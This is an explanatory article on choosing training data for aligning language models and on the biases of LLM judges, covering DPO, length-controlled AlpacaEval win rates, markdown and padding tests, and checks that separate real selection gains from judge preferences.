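# Data selection for language-model alignment and the biases of LLM judges

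## How training data is selected and how the result is judged

A large language model (LLM) first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not a good assistant, so developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Data selection means using a rule to choose a subset of those examples, in the hope of getting a better or cheaper model. To show that a rule works, researchers commonly train one model on the subset and another on all the examples, then use a third language model, the LLM judge, to compare the quality of their responses.

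LLM judges also favour features, such as length and formatting, that do not necessarily make a response better for the user. A systematic preference for a feature that does not help the user is called a judge bias. A measured gain from data selection can therefore combine real improvement with judge bias, and the usual experiment does not separate the two.

### Instruction data and preference pairs

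Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains a model on instructions paired with example responses. Training minimises the average of −log p(y | x), where x is an instruction, y its example response, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that response. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built the *Alpaca* dataset, which many selection experiments have since used. They took 175 instruction-response pairs written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which they attributed to the short answers of text-davinci-003.

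Writing a good example response is often harder than judging which of two responses is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used such human comparisons to fine-tune GPT-3. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into numbers. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two rewards:

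$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference in reward is thus the log-odds of winning. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2 means a chance of about 88%. A reward model r_φ is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. It learns its parameters φ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

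where 𝔼 is the average over a dataset D of preference pairs. The quantity inside σ is the reward margin: the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A pair with a margin of 0 contributes a loss of 0.69, and a pair with a margin of 2 only 0.13.

Developers originally used the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the model which best trades reward against drift satisfies

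$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

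Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to response y. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to the reference, lowers that of rejected ones, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. The quantity inside σ is again a reward margin. Researchers call it implicit because it is computed from the model's own probabilities, and they call a margin external when it comes from a separate reward model.

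*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the counterpart of Alpaca for preference pairs. It contains 63,967 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A higher-scored response can then serve as the chosen one and a lower-scored response as the rejected one, without a person having to compare them.

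### The usual experiment

Most selection methods score each example and keep those above a threshold. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods by where the score comes from: simple indicators (such as instruction length), a model of the kind to be trained, a strong outside model such as ChatGPT, or a small model that keeps costs down. For preference pairs, the score is often a reward margin.

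*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) reports a typical experiment on instruction data. Han and Huang scored each example by how much placing it in the prompt helped a model with related tasks. They then kept a tenth of WizardLM, a dataset of instructions that a language model had rewritten to be harder, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. GPT-4.1-mini compared this model's responses with those of the same model trained on the full data, reading each pair in both orders. The model trained on the selected tenth won more often than it lost, by a margin of about 17% of the prompts. *Add-One-In* (2025) follows the same design with GPT-4o as judge and describes judging by LLM as common practice.

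Three benchmarks recur in this work:

- AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions that represent what users asked of Alpaca's web demo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain the scoring: a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo itself, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the tested model. They added a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates by regression what the result would be if both responses were equally long.
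- MT-Bench, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, among them writing, reasoning and mathematics. Papers usually report the judge's average score out of ten.
- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult and mostly technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered them from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from an early GPT-4, in both orders.

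The judges are old by now, but the benchmarks remain in use: *AdaDPO* (2026) reports all three.

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) selects preference pairs with a method called BeeS, which combines external and implicit margins and favours pairs on which both are high. After a round of instruction tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model was trained with DPO on 6,000 selected pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback. It reached a raw win rate of 19.09% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 15.30% for training on the full dataset and 10.96% for training on 6,000 random pairs. The selection gain, meaning the advantage over a baseline model, is 3.8 points when the baseline is trained on the full data and 8.1 points when it is trained on a random subset of the same size.

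Researchers rely on LLM judges largely because they are cheap. Li and colleagues put an Arena-Hard run at $20 per model. There is also evidence that LLMs judge well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But a selection experiment requires finer distinctions than most experiments do, because it compares two copies of one model trained on overlapping data. Even a strong judge can be unreliable on close comparisons. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had to discard 58.3% of their AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of those on Arena-Hard because GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the responses. Judging in both orders and averaging over many prompts will cancel such errors, but not a judge's preference for something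 that one of the two models does more often.

### How a judge's bias becomes a selection gain

A judge's bias produces a gain when the selected data trains the model to show the feature that the judge favours. This can happen in three ways.

The selection score may share the judge's bias. AlpaGasus, an early method, had ChatGPT rate the Alpaca examples and dropped those with low ratings. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) criticises methods of this type for relying heavily on outside models. If ChatGPT overrates long responses, the filter keeps too many of them, the trained model writes longer responses, and a GPT-4 judge with the same bias prefers them. UltraFeedback carries the same risk, since GPT-4 scored the data and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2.0. Keeping the pairs with the largest score gaps then makes GPT-4's preferences, including any mistaken ones, more prominent in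 the training data.

Some developers guard against this. Cui and colleagues drew responses from models of different sizes within the same series, so that one style would appear at several levels of quality. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cruder precaution. The developers built preference pairs from the scores of a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, and for helpfulness kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. They also discarded every pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

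Selected data may also carry the favoured feature by accident. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audits preference pairs ranked by TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, three techniques for estimating how individual training examples affect a model's performance. None of them is designed to select by length. The chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs in the full pool and 39.9% in a random tenth. In the tenth that TracIn kept, the share was 80.6%; for influence functions it was 57.2% and for TRAK 45.3%. This shift towards short responses would hurt a model scored by a judge that favours long ones. The audit covers only the data, and the models trained on it may not have changed the length of their responses to match. Still, a selection rule that ignores length can double the share of pairs that favour the shorter response, and some other rule could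 favour longer ones.

Finally, researchers may keep and publish the methods that the judge happens to favour. Wang and colleagues define the best selection method as the one that maximises a chosen evaluation metric. When that metric is a judge's win rate, the search favours methods that match the judge's preferences, even if no one intends it to. In one of their comparisons, Deng and colleagues tried ten selection rules with GPT-4 as judge, and win rates on a summarisation task ranged from 1.75% to 83.25%. They also published the results for the losing rules, without which a reader could not tell how many rules had failed, or why.

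Chance can also make a method look better than it is. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best of ten equally good methods would look about 2.7 points better than average if their errors were independent. Retesting on new prompts would expose a lucky win, but not one due to the judge's bias, because the same judge would favour that method again. Dubois and colleagues suspected that some models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard had benefited from such a bias. When they controlled for length, the largest falls in rank were among open-source models tuned on preference feedback, as one would expect if these models had exploited the judge's bias towards longer responses.

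### A toy example, and the case for longer answers

A judge's preference for longer responses can make a model win even when it is no better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the log-odds of the selected-data model beating the full-data model are q + ℓ, where q is the difference in quality and ℓ is the effect of longer responses on the judge. If the models are equally good (q = 0) and ℓ = 0.4, the selected-data model wins with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%. If it is slightly worse (q = −0.2), it still wins about 55% of the time.

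The same term matters when both models face a stronger opponent, as they do on AlpacaEval 2.0. In another invented example, the full-data model wins 15% of its comparisons. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds gives the selected-data model about 21%. Deng and colleagues report gains over the full data of 3 to 8 points across several models, so a modest length effect could in principle produce gains of that size. This is not evidence that length caused their gains, and their length-controlled win rate also rose, from 17.32% to 19.53%.

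Not all of ℓ is bias, however. A longer answer may include a step that the shorter one omits, a needed warning or a second case that the user had not thought of, and a judge that prefers it for that reason is judging correctly. *BA-DPO* (2026) notes that length has no natural target, because the longer answer is sometimes better. It also found that one existing correction for length overshot, leaving a model that preferred the shorter response on the pairs examined.

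In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), two models trained on curated data averaged 340 and 335 words per response, against 152 for the baseline, and longer responses tended to win. The extra length may be part of what the curation was meant to achieve. It may also have won votes by itself, and the correlation cannot separate the two effects. Using human raters does not easily solve this problem. AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncontrolled because the human raters in their data also tended to prefer longer responses. Bias is clear only when the extra length adds no content, as with the reworded duplicate lists that Zheng and colleagues used to test their judges.

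### Checks that can tell the explanations apart

Six checks bear on whether a selection gain is real, and each has a blind spot.

- Length control estimates the win rate at equal length. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) treats the LC win rate as its main result for this reason. The adjustment can remove real merit along with bias, and it leaves other features of style alone unless researchers add them to the regression.
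- A random baseline is a random subset of the same size as the selected one. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of using less data. In one of the settings that Deng and colleagues tested, a random tenth gave an LC win rate of 31.51% and the full dataset 32.31%, so almost any subset would have looked efficient.
- A length-matched baseline is also random, but has the same length distribution as the selected data. If the selected data still win, the length of the training responses cannot be the whole explanation. Formatting or tone still could be.
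- Objective benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU or the school mathematics of GSM8K, have known answers and need no judge. They also miss a good deal. Zheng and colleagues point out that benchmarks like MMLU barely distinguish a model tuned for conversation from its untuned original, although users strongly prefer the tuned one.
- An unrelated judge is one that neither scored the training data nor comes from the same family as the model that did. This guards against preference leakage, a judge's favour for models trained on data from itself or a relative. Two unrelated judges may still both like long answers.
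- Human raters come closest to what the whole exercise is about. They are slow and expensive, and length can sway them too.

Different evaluations of the same model can disagree. In Han and Huang's WizardLM experiment, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the model trained on the selected tenth to the one trained on the full data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two models had nearly equal raw win rates, 6.11% for the selected data and 6.02% for the full data, but the LC win rate was lower for the selected data, at 13.13% compared with 14.75%. This suggests that the selected-data model wrote longer responses, although different prompts and a stronger opponent may also explain why AlpacaEval did not reproduce GPT-4.1-mini's preference. On the objective benchmarks, training on the selected data instead of the full data raised the MMLU score from 61.32% to 64.90% but lowered the GSM8K score from 55.42% to 52.84%.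 The main comparison included four rival selection methods but no random tenth, so it cannot show how much of these changes came from the selection rule and how much from training on less data.

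## What LLM judges reward apart from content

The stronger a judge's preference for features other than content, the more it can add to the measured gain from data selection. Researchers measure this preference in two main ways. They ask the judge to score separate qualities of a response and check which scores its overall verdict follows, or they change one feature without changing the content and count how many verdicts change.

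### Style and the overall score

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) rewrote the Arena-Hard instructions so that the judge gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five factors: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The tested models were mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, together with the untuned original, several GPT models and the tiny opt-125m. They correlated each factor's scores with the overall scores and averaged the results over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

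The 0.999 correlation between style and overall score does not prove that style decides the overall score. The same judge supplied both scores, so it may have given high marks for style to responses it preferred for other reasons. The models also ranged from nearly useless to very capable, and across such a range most measures of quality rise together. The differences between factors are more informative. Correctness correlated less strongly with the overall score than style did, and conciseness hardly correlated with it at all. One fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, whose responses Feuer and colleagues describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, ranked above GPT-4.

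In their second experiment, the researchers made four deliberately flawed versions of each response from the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge the responses again. GPT-4o mini wrote three of the versions, under instructions not to change or remove any factual claim. For the fourth, the researchers changed one important fact in each response, for instance by replacing "always" with "never".

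- Bland, repetitive wording lowered the score by 8%.
- A factual error lowered it by 13%.
- Compressing the response as far as possible lowered it by 63%.
- An obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

The comparison between tone and factual errors is not quite fair to the judge, because a new tone affects every sentence, while one altered fact is easy to miss. A small model like GPT-4o mini may also have lacked the knowledge to spot the error, and users dislike obnoxious assistants too. The penalty for compression is harder to justify. Compression was meant to preserve the facts, yet it lowered the score almost five times as much as a factual error did. With a judge like this one, a selection rule that taught a model to be brief could score far worse than one that taught it to make factual errors.

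### Nineteen objective benchmarks as a yardstick

Feuer and colleagues also assembled SOS-Bench, short for Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark. It pools 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction-following and safety, with 152,380 items in all, each with a known answer. They used it to compare three instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Training data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
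|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu-SFT-Mix, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered the world-knowledge score each time. The changes in instruction-following were within the margin of error, about 3.5 points. Safety improved, by 5 points in the Magpie model, but no objective score changed nearly as much as that model's Arena-Hard score, which rose from 18.0 to 40.8.

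The comparison between datasets is more worrying for anyone choosing training data. Before DPO, the Tulu mixture beat Magpie in all three of SOS-Bench's objective groups, but Magpie scored far higher on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge. Developers would therefore have picked different data depending on which benchmark they trusted.

Across a larger set of instruction datasets, Feuer and colleagues found that dataset size and prompt variety predicted the objective scores better than the curation method did. Arena-Hard was the exception. This finding is in tension with the claim that a small, well-chosen subset beats the whole dataset, but it does not refute it, because Feuer and colleagues compared different datasets, and testing selection requires comparing subsets of the same one.

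SOS-Bench is also an incomplete measure of quality. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 and 0.40 with LiveBench and HELM, two large collections of conventional tests. The human votes correlated with those two at only 0.65 and 0.68. So part of the disagreement between LLM judges and benchmarks also exists between people and benchmarks, and a judge that imitates people will reproduce it.

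### Markdown and position

A cleaner test of style keeps the content the same and changes only the formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this test on five judges between April and June 2025, using 50 questions. Each question had one answer, formatted both as plain prose and in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0 and a judge that always chose markdown would score 1.

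Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B 0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10. Asking the judges to reason step by step helped somewhat, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49.

Markdown may be easier to read, in which case these judges are right to prefer it. The results by topic give this some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, but Claude showed no preference in creative writing, where bullet points are of little use.

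For 30 of the pairs, Soumik asked two people which version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, the four judges with a strong preference for markdown chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

The human sample is tiny. One of the two annotators was Soumik, who knew the hypothesis, and a third person's answers were discarded because they chose the first response in all 30 pairs. The remaining two agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. Soumik puts the margin of error on the 57% at 13 points, which leaves Llama's 73% only just outside it. But Llama chose prose in just 3% of the pairs, so its preference was more lopsided than the 73% suggests. The gap for the two Gemini models is too large to attribute to chance in this sample, but two readers cannot represent users in general, let alone show on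 which topics users want bullet points.

Position bias, by contrast, has weakened. When Soumik showed the judges two identical responses, none favoured either position by more than 0.04 on the same scale. A judge that favours neither position can still contradict itself on close pairs, as GPT-4o did on AlpacaEval.

Newer judges are also less affected by the order of the responses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the two responses in 439 pairs and measured how often each judge's verdict changed, then subtracted how often it changed when the same prompt was repeated. The net rate was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4o, and at most 6% for each of five LLM judges from 2026.

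### Padding tests and why they disagree

Tests for length bias usually have a language model pad a response with redundant phrases. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) included such a test in CALM, a set of automated tests for twelve judge biases. They padded the worse of two answers and counted a judge as robust if it did not switch to that answer.

This design can detect a judge that rewards padding but not one that penalizes it, because the judge had already rejected the worse answer before it was padded. Lukassen and colleagues therefore ran the test twice on 500 questions in mathematics and science, padding first the worse answer and then the better one. Both answers to each question reached the correct result, but the worse one was less clear. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each judge chose the padded answer.

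| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding wherever it appeared. All five judges from 2026 penalized it, but this is barely visible in the first column because they chose the worse answer in only 2% to 6% of cases before padding, and that rate could not fall much.

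Penalizing padding may not be a bias. In one example, the answer to a sum about the price of a pen is padded with phrases like "interestingly enough" and a long statement of its conclusion. This answer and its rival are both correct, but the padded one has lost the clarity that made it better, so a reader might well prefer the rival. Lukassen and colleagues count the changed verdicts as bias because the instructions told the judges to ignore length, but those verdicts may be right for a user who wants a readable answer.

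In Soumik's padding test, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 in favour of the longer response, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) were near zero. With 50 pairs, the standard error of such a score can reach 0.14, so the last two are compatible with no preference. The judges could still recognise substance. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

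Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. The judges are different models, about a year apart. Soumik's padding expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding "detail and elaboration" that a reader might welcome, whereas Lukassen and colleagues added deliberately redundant phrases. The expansion also failed in 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, where the padded version came out shorter than the original.

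The prompt also matters. Soumik's basic prompt asked for little more than a verdict and reasons. With a prompt that asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.14. A label such as "prefers long answers" therefore applies only to a judge used with a particular prompt and test material.

The way an answer is written still affects newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues also used CALM's rewrites in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the five 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. GPT-4o mini had shown a similar bias against sarcasm two years earlier. GPT-4-Turbo wrote these versions and may have made the explanations less clear when it changed the tone, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

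### One feature, different judges

Judges may treat natural differences in length differently from those created by rewriting responses. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used responses as models wrote them. Its larger dataset, SciArena, contains votes by 102 researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, all with citations. Four LLM judges voted on the same pairs in both orders. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding constant the number and variety of citations and the amount of unique content.

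A response that was one standard deviation longer than its rival was more likely to win, by 11.1 points with Gemma 3-27B as judge, 10.1 with Llama 3.3-70B and 9.4 with Qwen3-30B. The estimate was zero for Skywork-Critic-70B, which its developers had trained specifically to judge, and −1.2 points for the human voters, which is not distinguishable from zero.

A selection rule could make a model's answers longer by that amount without changing their quality. If the estimates reflect cause and effect, the model's win rate would then be about 60% under three of these judges and 50% under Skywork-Critic, so the published gain from selection would depend on which judge the researchers used.

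Hou and colleagues stress that the regression cannot establish cause and effect, and longer answers may differ in ways it did not measure. The human result also does not carry over to other data. On ResearchQA, a smaller set of 169 pairs, the same increase in length was associated with a gain of 21.4 points among human experts, but only 5.9 to 11.2 among the three judges that favour length. A judge that gives length too much weight on one set of questions may therefore give it too little on another.

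Skywork-Critic is also biased. On SciArena, a response with one standard deviation more citations lost 12.8 points with this judge, compared with 3.5 with human voters. Explicitly instructing the four judges to disregard length had little effect, as each gave the same verdict as before in at least 97% of cases.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven LLM judges and seven reward models. They took pairs of responses that people had ranked and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite both, removing a feature from the better response and adding it to the worse one. They then measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

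Length overturned 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 13% of Kimi-K2's, 31% of o4-mini's, 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and 74% of those made by Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging. But attractive formatting affected Claude more than o4-mini, overturning 22% of Claude's correct verdicts and 14% of o4-mini's.

Among the reward models, which supply the external margins used in selection, length overturned between 12.5% and 38% of correct verdicts, and formatting between 20% and 50%. A model's accuracy on ordinary pairs did not show how susceptible it was. Two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B were both right about 83% of the time before the rewriting, yet length overturned 15.5% of one's correct verdicts and 38% of the other's. A researcher could choose either for its accuracy, but the two would select quite different pairs when length and quality conflict.

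Zhou and colleagues computed these percentages only on rewritten pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human ranking. For length, only 291 of 500 pairs passed this filter. Changing the length of two responses without changing their relative quality is evidently difficult, even with instructions to change nothing else. The filter is also an LLM judge with its own biases.

### From a biased judge to an inflated gain

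The size of an inflated gain also depends on how much more often one model uses the feature that the judge favours. Suppose two models write equally good content, but one uses markdown in 60% of its responses and the other in 50%. If they do so independently, only the first uses markdown on 30% of prompts, and only the second on 20%. A judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.76 would then give the first model 0.76 × (30 − 20), or 7.6 percentage points more wins than losses. If both models used markdown equally often, the bias would give neither a net advantage.

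None of the experiments above measures that difference for a selection method. They also deliberately exaggerate the feature, and padding that nearly triples a response's length is weak evidence about two models whose average lengths differ by a tenth. The direction of the bias can change too, since most judges of 2024 would have overrated a method that made responses wordier, whereas the judges of 2026 might underrate it and hide a real improvement.

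None of the 2026 studies tested GPT-4 Turbo, the most important judge here because it determines the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Feuer and colleagues did use an early version of it for part of their work. GPT-4o, the judge in *Add-One-In*, was nearly neutral towards both markdown and padding under Soumik's basic prompt, so gains measured with GPT-4o are harder to attribute to either. To show that a method benefits from a bias, researchers have to find the relevant feature in both the selected data and the trained model's responses, then measure how much of the gain remains when the compared responses no longer differ in that feature.

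## Length-controlled win rates and what they leave uncorrected

For the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues kept the original responses and verdicts and used regression to correct for length. Researchers could also find out how much of a gain is due to length by having both models write responses of equal length and judging them again, but it is hard to equalize length without changing the content.

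### Deriving the LC win rate

They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's probability, for each prompt x, that the tested model m beats the baseline b (GPT-4 Turbo):

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta_x / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

All the Greek letters here are single numbers, unrelated to the network parameters in the DPO loss.

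- The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, in log-odds.
- In the length term, Δ_x is the length of the tested model's response minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ is the strength of the link between length and winning.
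- In the instruction term, γ_x stands for how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b for how much that affects the tested model's chances. This term does not represent a bias. It makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimated γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard together, then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged, and φ depends on how one model's results vary from prompt to prompt. If the model wins more often where its response is unusually long compared with GPT-4 Turbo's, φ is positive. If the judge disliked length, φ would be negative, and the correction would raise a wordy model's score.

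If both responses were equally long, Δ_x would be 0 and the length term would vanish. The LC win rate is the average of the predictions that remain:

$$\text{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model has a model term of −1, φ = 0.8 and s = 500 characters, and is tested on three prompts. On prompt A, its response is 500 characters longer than the baseline's. The log-odds are therefore −1 + 0.8 × tanh(1) + 1 = 0.61, which gives a 65% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%.

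| Prompt | Extra length | Instruction term | Chance of winning | Chance at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | +1 | 65% | 50% |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 44% | 27% |
| C | 0 | −1 | 12% | 12% |
| Average | | | 40.3% | 29.6% |

The LC win rate of 29.6% is a prediction rather than a count of verdicts, because the judge never saw equally long responses to prompts A and B.

As with an ordinary win rate, the formula gives a model 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. The fitted coefficients can also be used to predict the equal-length result between any two models on the leaderboard. A selection experiment could therefore directly estimate how the model trained on selected data would do against the one trained on the full data, instead of comparing each with GPT-4 Turbo.

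### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own default answers rose from 22.9% when brief to 64.3% when verbose, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control reduced the spread for Mixtral-8x7B from 11 points to less than one. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from being verbose (18.2% to 30.3%), compared with 15 before the correction. Some of the remaining gains may be deserved, because a model told to be brief can leave out things the user wanted.

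AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes when it used the raw win rate, and 0.98 when it used the LC win rate. With so few models, the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Two simpler corrections did slightly worse than the LC win rate: dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96, and averaging separately over the prompts where the model wrote more and those where it wrote less gave 0.95.

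Controlling for length changed individual scores a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. An open model based on Mistral and tuned with DPO, whose responses were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

A correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that the LC win rate can rank very different models, but much weaker evidence that it can rank two versions of one model. Gains from data selection are often only a few points, whereas AlpacaEval's leaderboard runs from models that win about 2% of comparisons to one that wins 50%. Over that range, a score can be wrong by several points and still put nearly every model in the right place.

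### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object to correcting for length after the fact. They assume that the quality of a response is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and they define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They measure it as an entropy, and it grows with length.

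To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo write answers that varied in either desirability or information mass while the other stayed roughly constant, and then judge them against its normal answers. Toxic, illogical or inconsistent answers with about the same information mass lost clearly. Detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. Pasting the same answer three times, which adds length but no information, brought the win rate below 50%, so this judge did not reward length as such. But that result also undermines the definition of desirability, because repetition made the answer both longer and less desirable.

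Their alternative benchmark, AdapAlpaca, replaces AlpacaEval's single reference answer with five written by GPT-4 Turbo, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested response with the reference from the same range.

Hu and colleagues recruited 25 technology workers familiar with language models to vote on the same comparisons as the judge. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for answers that were richly detailed, relevant and logical.

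| Prompt | Humans, original reference | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Humans, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The LC win rate differs from the human votes on the original comparisons by 7 to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable. That comparison is unfair because the raters saw answers of unequal length and could take length into account, while the LC win rate estimates the result at equal length. It is better to compare it with the raters' votes on length-matched answers, from which it differs by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. AdapAlpaca comes within about a point of those votes, but its task is easier because its judge saw the same matched pairs as the raters, so no prediction was needed.

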